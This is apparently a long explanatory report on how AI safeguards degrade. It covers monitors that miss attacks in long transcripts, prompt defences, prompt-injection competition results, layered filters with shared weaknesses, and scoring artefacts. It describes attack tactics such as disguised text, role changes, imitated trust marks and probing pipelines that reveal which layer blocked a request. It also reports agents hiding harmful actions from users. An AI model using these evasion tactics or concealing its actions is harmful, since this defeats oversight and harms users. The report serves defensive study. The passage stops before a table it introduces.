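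Suppose harmless conversations change so that their average score rises from 0 to 1. The 200 highest-scoring conversations now all score above about 4.54, and the reviewers miss 71% of the attacks, although neither the attacks nor the monitor has changed. With a filter, the same change would cause more false alarms and users would complain, but with a monitor the missed attacks stay unread in the queue.

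An operator may never find out about a missed case. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations helps only if harmful ones are fairly common. If one in 100,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. Published detection rates therefore come mostly from attacks that testers planted.

### Long inputs and transcripts

AI systems now work on much longer texts than most detectors were trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies how this affects probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input instead of its text. The researchers trained most of the probes on short requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on requests placed among large amounts of harmless code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

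| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Probe that gives some tokens more weight | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| Redesigned probe | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |

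Averaging token scores across the whole input fails because the harmless text dilutes the signal. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only about one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token input. Using only the highest-scoring tokens causes false alarms, because a long harmless input contains so many tokens that at least one is likely to score high by chance. The redesigned probe averages scores over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which mostly avoids both problems.

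Kramár and colleagues compared only short and very long attacks, so their results don't show whether detection declines gradually or drops suddenly at lengths in between. The redesigned probe was also vulnerable to changes other than length, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Google has used these findings in the probes that now protect Gemini.

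Larger models also have trouble with long texts when they act as monitors. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger asked three leading models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, to find dangerous actions in transcripts of coding agents. The models missed a subtly dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when it appeared on its own. Real transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely used more than 100,000.

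Monitors were worst at detecting a harmful action when harmless activity came both before and after it. In one test of this kind, detection fell to 5% for a model that didn't reason before answering. Reminding the monitor of its task throughout the transcript helped it find obvious attacks, but not subtle ones surrounded by harmless activity.

### Violations that one transcript can't reveal

Some violations leave little or no trace in a transcript. Suppose a company's assistant tells a customer that their delivery address is 12 Mill Lane. If that address belongs to another customer, the assistant has leaked private data, but a monitor reading only that conversation can't tell. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for any monitor that reads one transcript at a time:

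balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + D/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of clean transcripts passed. *D* measures how different violating and clean transcripts are, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. When *D* is 0, even the best possible monitor does no better than chance.

Xu varied D by making some leaks obvious, such as giving a blood group where the customer had asked for an address. Nine language models, most of them much less capable than the best current models, did no better than guessing when D was 0, as the formula requires. When D was 1, a 20-line program got every case right, but the models averaged 60.9%. In a related test, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so most of the shortfall came from their not knowing what to look for.

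A monitor can get around the limit by running the same request again with different private data in the system and comparing the two answers. When Xu's monitors compared only the information the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that part of the answer but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere. When they compared the whole answer, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of traffic that contained no leak, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

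## How well do instructions in the prompt hold up as a defence?

A filter checks text from outside the model, but a prompt defence is just more text for the model to read. Suppose a shop's assistant answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. The shop can defend it with text in three main ways:

- It can state rules in the system prompt, which the model reads before every conversation. One rule might be never to refund more than £50 without a manager's approval.
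- It can mark where each email begins and ends, and tell the model to treat everything between the marks as information rather than orders.
- It can add a reminder after each email that the task is to answer the customer's question, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the shop.

A model may not follow the instructions in its prompt, because it bases its reply on everything in its input. That input might include both a shop's refund limit and an email claiming that head office has just raised the limit to £500. The model will usually apply the shop's limit, but that depends on how the instruction and the email are worded.

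A prompt defence also has no threshold to adjust. If a filter misses too many attacks, the operator can lower its threshold and estimate how many more false alarms will follow, but with a prompt defence the operator can only reword the prompt and test it again. Stricter wording can also make the assistant less useful, because an assistant that ignores every instruction in an email can't help a customer who asks for delivery to a different address.

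Safety instructions in a system prompt have had mixed results. Anthropic tests its models both without a system prompt and on Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes such instructions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But they made no clear difference in longer conversations about elections. Three recent models responded appropriately in those conversations 90% to 91% of the time without the system prompt and 87% to 91% of the time on Claude.ai.

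### Ten kinds of attack

A defence can work well against one kind of prompt injection and badly against another. In *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) wrote 250 attack prompts, 25 in each of ten categories, and tested them against three increasingly strict levels of defence. The first blocks suspicious keywords, the second also checks for unusual structure, and the third also checks the prompt's purpose.

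These levels are filters rather than prompt defences, and the target was a simulation, not a language model. An attack counted as a success if it got past the filters. The table therefore shows how uneven a defence can be across categories, but not how well a model follows instructions.

| Kind of attack | Keywords | Plus structure | Plus intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded or disguised text | 84% | 72% | 76% |
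| Attack split into parts | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| Flattery and promises | 64% | 52% | 48% |
| Emotional appeals | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| False claim that the task is finished | 52% | 36% | 32% |
| Threats | 48% | 48% | 32% |
| Fictional framing | 64% | 36% | 28% |
| Direct orders to ignore instructions | 36% | 24% | 24% |
| Orders inside code or data | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Giving the model a new role | 68% | 28% | 12% |
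| Average | 56% | 43% | 36% |

The strictest level stopped 88% of the prompts that gave the model a new role, but only 24% of those written in encoded or disguised text. An attacker who chose the right category would succeed about twice as often as the average suggests.

With 25 prompts per category, each prompt changes the measured rate by four percentage points. A measured rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 89%, and a measured rate of 12% with a true rate between about 4% and 30%. The top and bottom of the table clearly differ, but another 25 prompts per category could easily reorder the middle.

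Wang reports that disguised text got through more often at the strictest level than at the one before, and attributes this to a blind spot in the intent check. The figure looks like a mistake, because if each level only adds checks, as Wang describes, a stricter level can't let through a prompt that a looser one blocked.

Wang also gives a 97.6% success rate for disguised text combined with an emotional appeal, but this figure comes from a formula rather than a test. The formula treats the two methods as independent chances of getting through, which gives 87%, then adds about 11 points because the methods are supposed to complement each other. A real combined prompt might do worse, since it gives the filter two things to detect.

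### Agents under repeated attack

Tests on real agents are more informative. An agent's input has separate, marked sections for the system prompt, the user's messages and the material it fetches, such as web pages and emails. Developers train models not to follow instructions in the fetched material. Prompt injection tests measure how well models resist these instructions, but rarely show how much of the resistance comes from the prompt and how much from the training.

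*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

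The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. People could break the same scenario repeatedly, so this doesn't mean every scenario would eventually have failed. In the main competition, Opus 4.5 never failed in 24 of the 37 scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all of them.

Some of the lines steepened abruptly, and on two models this coincided with the discovery of reusable attacks. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attackers can also imitate the marks meant to separate trusted from untrusted text. When Dziemian and colleagues tried a selection of successful attacks on all the models, those with imitation marks succeeded about 30% of the time, which put them among the three most effective types.

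Few developers publish success rates for repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, only Anthropic's included them. In the table below, the figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's system cards. Most of the figures are from benchmarks run by Gray Swan, the security firm that organised the competition. The last column shows what the success rate would be at the highest number of attempts if every scenario were equally vulnerable.

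| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts tested | If equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | – | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | – | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, September benchmark | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% after 15 | 9% |
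| Claude Opus 5, September benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% after 15 | 1% |

On Opus 4.5, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the attack success rate by about 29 percentage points. The rate rose quickly over the first few attempts and more slowly after that, with no sign of a sudden jump. It ended far below 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

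On the three newest Claude models, attacks succeeded at least once in ten attempts seven to nine times as often as they did in a single attempt. The failures therefore can't come mainly from a few scenarios where the defence fails every time. But 15 attempts are too few to show whether the success rate levels off with more attempts.

These percentages also depend on the set of attacks. In July, Anthropic reported that 15 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. By September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic had started testing with some of its filters on.

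Test results also depend on which models the attacks had already worked on. In the experiment by Dziemian and colleagues, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, but attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A benchmark built from attacks on weaker models can therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

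### Coding, computer use and browsing

Agents that write code, operate a computer through its screen or browse the web encounter hostile text in different places. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts on coding agents, 3.1% on computer-use agents and 4.8% on agents that used other tools, such as email. The order varied between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts, nearly twice the rate when it used other tools.

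Anthropic also tests coding and computer use with an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on earlier Claude models. It makes 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, professional testers wrote the attacks, with ten attempts per scenario. The table shows the September results for Opus 5 with reasoning on. The added safeguards are probes that check fetched material for injected instructions and, for browsing, a second filter that can block the agent's actions.

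| Setting | Successful attempts, without added safeguards | With them | Scenarios broken, without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.09% | 0% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Coding looks fairly safe in the first row and very unsafe in the second, where the same scenarios faced a stronger attacker. Gray Swan had trained that attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Two levels of attacker are too few to show whether protection faded steadily between them or collapsed at some point. The probes cut the success rate per attempt by four-fifths, but the stronger attacker still broke every scenario within 200 attempts.

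The stronger attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios that the test uses, so Anthropic considers it a stress test rather than a forecast. The coding results also partly reflect an older model, Opus 4.8, because one of Anthropic's filters passes some requests to it. Opus 4.8 handled 57% of requests in the first coding test. In July, before Anthropic included that filter in the test, the original attacker succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts. But the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself, so the older model can't explain all of the 91%.

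Browser results have improved more convincingly. In an earlier Anthropic test, the first version of its browser safeguards reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved version cut it to 1.4%. In July, no attack got past Opus 5 with its full safeguards in 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September result was also zero, but the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would block attacks designed for them.

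Without the added safeguards, Fable 5.1's browser failures were concentrated in a few scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, all in ten of the 110 scenarios, where their success rate was 29%. If every attempt had carried the same 2.6% risk, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 26 scenarios.

### One success can be a completed theft

Someone still has to act on a chatbot's harmful answer, but an agent acts by itself, so a single successful injection can send private files to a stranger or make a payment before the user notices. In one of the competition's scenarios, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user misses the deadline.

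The competition's headline rates leave out many harmful actions because, in most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply a rate of about 2%, four times the official 0.5%.

Even a 0.5% attack success rate can be serious for one person. If someone's agent reads one hostile web page a day and each has an independent 0.5% chance of success, there is about an 84% chance that at least one will succeed within a year. Most people's agents presumably meet far fewer hostile pages, but an attacker can also send one email to thousands of people. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.5% chance of obeying it, about five users will lose whatever the attacker was after, so the safeguard will have failed completely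 for them even though the developer measures a failure rate of only 0.5%.

An attacker who tests the email first could succeed much more often. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, the Claude and GPT models failed again at least half the time. Someone who sent only emails that had already worked might succeed against hundreds of the 1,000 users instead of five. The real number would probably be lower, because competitors could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which a stranger emailing 1,000 users couldn't do.

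### When a prompt defence is worth using

A prompt defence costs almost nothing because it needs no training and no second model. An operator who notices a new scam can add a rule against it within hours. Prompt defences can also stop careless attacks, and two of those that Nasr and colleagues tested did so.

But adaptive attacks nearly always got past the same two defences, so a prompt defence mainly helps against attackers who don't try very hard. It is also hard to know when a prompt defence is good enough. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts, Willison (2026) pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through, and advised against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage.

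Following that advice, the shop could use its prompt to tell the assistant to be polite, keep to the subject and ignore orders in emails, because an occasional lapse would do little harm. The payment software should enforce the £50 limit on refunds, because it can reject a larger refund whatever the assistant has read.

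## Do several safeguards together fail more gradually than one?

A shop that states its refund limit in the assistant's prompt and enforces it in the payment software has two layers of protection, and an oversized refund goes out only if both fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include it in their safety plans, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues note in *STACK* (2026).

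If layered safeguards fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss only 0.1%. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten such layers, which would all fail together only once in ten billion times. But if all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, they are no better than a single layer and still fail 10% of the time.

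### What a shared weakness does

Suppose each layer still misses 10% of attacks, but 5% of attacks defeat all three layers and the other misses are independent. Testing the layers separately would give the same results as before, but together they would let through about 5% of attacks, fifty times as many as independent layers would. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, because nearly all the attacks that get past the first three would get past it too.

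For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both layers miss 10%, this comes to 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguard layers miss the same actions. The layers check each action that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as checkers each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both models, but 5.2% did. Yang also paired one of these models with 174 fixed rules that flag dangerous patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed 1.3%, about the rate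 expected if their misses were independent.

To express what a stack is worth, Yang calculates how many independent layers would do equally well:

equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) / log(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own rates. By this measure, the two language models together were equivalent to 1.3 layers, and the rules plus one model were equivalent to 2.1. Using models from different companies made little difference.

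A layer's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule set, the rule set missed about a fifth fewer actions. But a stack of three language models was already catching every action that the new rules caught.

The near-independence of rules and language models may not hold elsewhere. On another team's collection of risky code, such pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Also, nobody in Yang's tests was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them.

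### A later but steeper failure

Adding layers can make the failure rate rise more steeply as pressure grows. Suppose three independent layers come under the same pressure, and the miss rate of each rises from 10% to 50%. A single layer would then let through five times as many attacks. The share that gets past all three together would rise from 0.1% to 12.5%, a 125-fold increase. Three layers always let through fewer attacks than one, but their combined failure rate stays low for longer and then climbs faster.

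If the pressure affects one layer at a time, the stack fails more gradually. When one layer stops working altogether, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Losing a second layer raises it to 10%, and losing the third raises it to 100%. A developer who notices the first loss can repair that layer while the other two still provide some protection.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that rewording harmful requests can weaken refusal training and filters together. The experiment used 647 requests, each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. The table shows results for Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, and Qwen3Guard, one of the filters from Young's tests, set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The model counts as failing if it complies in at least one of eight answers. The last two columns are calculated from Karne's published rates.

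| Wording | Model complies | Filter misses | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1.9% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Direct | 11.0% | 11% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Indirect | 52.6% | 60% | 39% | 32% |

From the blunt to the indirect wordings, the model's failures rose 28-fold and joint failures more than 80-fold. The second ratio is rough because it starts from only three requests, but the rise is clearly steeper for the two layers together. People rated nearly all of a sample of answers to softened requests as harmful, so the model wasn't simply answering milder questions.

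Both layers seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne shifted the filter's activations in the direction that distinguishes blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text. The filter then flagged every indirect request that the model had answered, compared with 26% before.

In Karne's test, no pair of filters blocked more requests than the best single filter. Karne tested seven filters and probes, alone and in all 21 pairs, on 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. A pair blocked a request if either filter flagged it. The best single filter let 153 requests through, and the best pair let 163 through at the same false alarm rate.

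Correlation explains only part of that result. Two filters together raise more false alarms than one, so each needs a higher threshold to stay within the same limit, and each then misses more attacks. Even if the two filters in the best pair had failed independently at those thresholds, they would have let 149 requests through, barely fewer than the best filter alone. Averaging their scores instead let 133 through.

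### Seven safeguards on one model

The earlier comparison, in which a filter cut an attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, comes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, first published in August 2026. The study tests seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, using an attack that adapts to each safeguard and makes three attempts on each of 100 harmful requests. Only the filter, called a guard model, had a large effect. With five of the other six safeguards, the success rate stayed within the margin of error for the model with no safeguard (69% to 79%). The sixth, which compares the model's answers across slightly altered copies of a prompt, lowered the rate to 65%.

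The study measures three ways in which two safeguards can "fail together". They may be vulnerable on the same requests when an attacker works on each separately, they may let through the same prompt, or they may fail as a combined system.

When the attacker worked on each safeguard separately, the correlations between pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard, rather than from shared weaknesses. Even two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. After allowing for the difficulty of each request, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

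When the safeguards received identical prompts, two of them had a correlation of 1.00 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, and the model answered as if they weren't there. A tester who didn't also test the model without safeguards could easily mistake this result for a shared blind spot.

The researchers then attacked six safeguards as a combined system, leaving out the guard model. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 65% against the strongest of the six alone. If the six had failed independently, their separate rates would imply about 14%. All six had failed separately on 47% of requests, which is a closer prediction but still too low.

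The study attributes the remaining gap to interactions between the safeguards. But chance failures in the separate attacks probably explain much of it, because the prediction includes a request only if all six attacks succeeded on it. For a pair of filters that blocked almost nothing, and so had little chance to interact, the same method predicted that the attack would succeed on 65% of requests, and it succeeded on 72%.

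The full stack of seven safeguards let through 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, so the guard model provided nearly all the protection. But a different attack, which used about one-thirtieth as many candidate prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time.

Interactions between safeguards explain some of the false refusals. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while the model alone refused eight. Of those 83 prompts, 23 had passed every safeguard when each was tested separately, so a developer who estimated the stack's false refusals from the separate tests would have expected 60.

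### Pipelines that reveal which layer blocked a request

Several safeguards together can look strong until someone designs an attack for them. McKenzie and colleagues protected Qwen3-14B, an open model, with one filter on its input and another on its output. The filters cut the success rate of existing attacks to 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests for help with severely harmful acts. An attack that targeted the filters one after another succeeded on 71% of those requests, and a version developed on a different pipeline succeeded on 33%.

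The thresholds already favored the defender, since the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. The filters still gave some protection, because the attack on the layers was less successful than an ordinary attack on the model without filters. Text that gets past a filter can distract the model from the request.

A pipeline is weaker if it reveals which layer blocked a request. The attacker can then see which layers they have already got past, like a thief who hears each dial of a lock click at the right position. If the lock has three dials of 100 positions each, the thief can solve them one by one in about 150 tries on average, compared with about 500,000 if they must guess the whole combination.

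Real layers are harder to defeat separately than the dials of a lock, because a change that gets an attack past one layer can make it fail against another. The difference in effort may therefore be much smaller than with the lock, but it still favours the attacker.

McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that an attacker could work it out for GPT-5. They recommend making every refusal look alike and running all the layers even after one has blocked a request, so that an attacker can't tell from the response time which layer blocked it. An attacker could still develop an attack on a similar pipeline elsewhere. Developers can make that harder by keeping their filters private and training them on private data.

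### Training methods with shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask whether different methods for training AI systems to be safe would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven methods against seven conditions that might cause failure, including sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to share human goals, and tasks that are as hard to check as to do.

Learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to train a stronger one all fit easily into current training, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. A developer who used all three might not get much more protection than from using one.

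Two other methods complement each other better. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers adjust a model's internal activations directly. Dung and Mai think that debate could expose a model that only pretends to share human goals, while representation engineering might not. They think most of the other conditions that threaten debate are less of a threat to representation engineering. Both methods could still fail if a model behaved well in training but generalised dangerously to new situations.

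These are theoretical judgements, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two methods that could both fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail at the same time. The analysis is more useful for choosing which methods to test together than for estimating how safe a combination would be. It also suggests that a less reliable method can add more to a combination than a more reliable one if its weaknesses differ from those of the other methods, much as Yang's rules added more to one language model than a second language model did.

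### When layers buy time

Layers can be worth having even if an attacker eventually gets past them all. McKenzie and colleagues used 507 hours of computing on high-end processors to develop their strongest attack, and such a search also sends many suspicious requests to the service. If a monitor has a 1% chance of detecting the attacker at each blocked attempt, an attacker who needs ten attempts has about a 90% chance of going undetected, while one who needs 300 has about a 5% chance.

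Extra time makes failure more gradual only if the developer uses it to respond. If the developer closes the attacker's account or repairs the weakened layer before the others fail, an attack that would have defeated the whole stack causes only a partial loss of protection. If nobody reads the alerts, the attack just takes longer. An attack developed on a similar pipeline also gives the developer less warning. The version that succeeded on 33% of requests used at most 40 attempts per request on the target and took only 15 hours of computing to develop.

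If a developer ran every layer on every request, they would also see when one layer catches something that another has missed. These near misses can reveal a weakness before any harmful answer gets out, but they are rarer relative to complete failures when the layers share weaknesses. In Karne's test, the model answered 12 blunt requests and the filter caught nine of them, or three near misses for every request that got past both layers. The model also answered 340 indirect requests, of which the filter caught about 88, or roughly one near miss for every three requests that got through.

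## When is a sudden failure an artefact of the measurement?

The shape of a degradation profile depends on both the safeguard and how the tester scored the answers. Scoring can produce a sudden drop even when the safeguard weakened gradually, and averaging can hide a drop that was really there. The choice of requests also affects the shape. Biroli showed that a small test set can produce an exponential curve just by running out of hard requests.

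### Pass marks

Suppose a chatbot's answers to a harmful request become slightly more detailed with each turn of a conversation. A judge rates the harmful detail from 0 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as a failure. The average rating rises by 5 points per turn, and individual ratings vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.

| Average detail | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2% |
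| 45 | 16% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 55 | 84% |
| 60 | 98% |

The safeguard seems to collapse within four turns, although the average answer becomes only 50% more detailed. If the scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 20, the failure rate would rise only from 31% to 69% over the same four turns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a yes-or-no benchmark reports the probability that a score exceeds a threshold, which can change sharply even when the scores change smoothly.

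Moving the pass mark is a good way to check whether a sudden failure is an artefact of the measurement. In the example, raising it from 50 to 70 would make the failure appear four turns later. If the chatbot had instead gone straight from a bare refusal to a complete answer, the failure would appear at the same turn wherever the tester put the pass mark.

Real judges have pass marks like this. One of the judges that Nguyen and colleagues used is a language model that rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. Refusals score 0, and other answers score

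(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

An answer counts as a success for the attacker if it scores above 0.5. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it doesn't count, but another point on either scale would make it a success.

Nguyen and colleagues also published the average scores, which came within about five percentage points of the success rates for all 24 combinations of attack and model. Nearly every answer must therefore have scored close to 0 or close to 1, so the continuous scale added little information. The models may have either refused or complied in full. The scoring may also have hidden partial compliance, because the judge was told to give the higher rating when in doubt, and only the highest score counted where an attack produced several answers.

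### Twenty steps that must all succeed

Scoring a long task as all or nothing can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*²⁰.

| Success per step | Average steps completed correctly | All 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 85% | 17 | 4% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
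| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

From the first row to the last, the number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of completing the whole task rises about 70-fold.

This arithmetic was central to a debate about "emergent abilities", which large language models have and smaller ones lack. Researchers had reported that skills such as adding long numbers appeared suddenly as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring method.

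"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on adding four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear suddenly as size increased when only completely correct answers counted, but performance improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many errors they contained. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. It also deliberately produced a jump in image classifiers' performance by giving them credit only for getting several images right in a row.

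Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. Later experiments support this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points in multiple-choice tests even when the metric is the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, retrained 80 copies of a small Qwen model, each with its last layer reset at random. When a tenth of the training data was multiple-choice questions, the copies split into two groups, depending on whether they had learned to answer in the right format. The split remained under a continuous metric.

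*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that all emergent abilities were mirages.

A tester can check whether a safeguard's sudden failure is an artefact by scoring the same answers with a continuous metric. The failure may then look gradual, or it may still look sudden. When Chen and colleagues disturbed models' weights, the sudden drops in performance became smooth curves once the benchmark measured probabilities.

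### Harms that need every step

Wei also objects that an all-or-nothing metric is often the right one. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no use to them. Some harms are also all-or-nothing. If a weapon works only when all 20 steps are right, a plan with 19 correct steps may do no damage, so the jump from 1% to 82% is a real jump in danger. But each step becomes more reliable gradually, so a tester who measures the steps gets some warning.

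AISI has an example from testing models' capabilities rather than safeguards. It had seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With the same amount of computing, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. The best single run reached step 22, so counting only complete attacks would have given all seven models a score of zero. AISI reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts.

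If every step were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, an average of 9.8 steps would imply a 91% chance of success per step and a 5% chance of finishing. Raising the chance per step to just over 98% would be enough to finish 60% of the time. (AISI's later tests may have allowed more computing, so not all of the rise need come from a better model.)

All-or-nothing scoring can also miss an effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of biology tasks. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

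Only nine people finished the sequence, so the first comparison could have missed even a large effect. Using all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This range is compatible with no benefit or a substantial one.

People can also retry a step that fails. If each step has an 80% chance of success, allowing one retry per step raises that chance to 96% and the chance of completing all 20 steps from 1% to 44%. A test that allows only one attempt per step would therefore show the sudden failure later than it would happen in practice.

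### Averages that hide a cliff

Averaging has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of 100-turn conversations, requests with sharp but evenly spread breaking points produced a straight line.

Trying every request twice at the same level of stress can show whether a steady rise in the average failure rate hides sudden failures on individual requests. Suppose the average failure rate is 50% at turn 50. If the safeguard has a sharp breaking point for each request, it will fail both times on half of the requests and neither time on the other half. If it has weakened gradually to a 50% chance of failure on every request, it will fail both times on only a quarter of them.

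Averages can also hide sudden improvements in what models learn. A model's average error usually falls smoothly during training, but *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) found sudden improvements on groups of similar examples when each group was measured separately. In an experiment on addition by Zhao and colleagues, the average accuracy across many training runs rose fairly smoothly with model size, while the most common accuracy jumped from low to high.

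Gaps between measurements can also make a gradual change look sudden. That may have happened in the fine-tuning experiment by Peng and colleagues, who took no measurements between zero and ten harmful examples.

### One set of attacks, three sets of results

The choice of judge can change which attack looks most dangerous. In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They scored the results separately with a program that looks for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the language model that rates how specific and convincing responses are. The table shows the average success rates over the three models.

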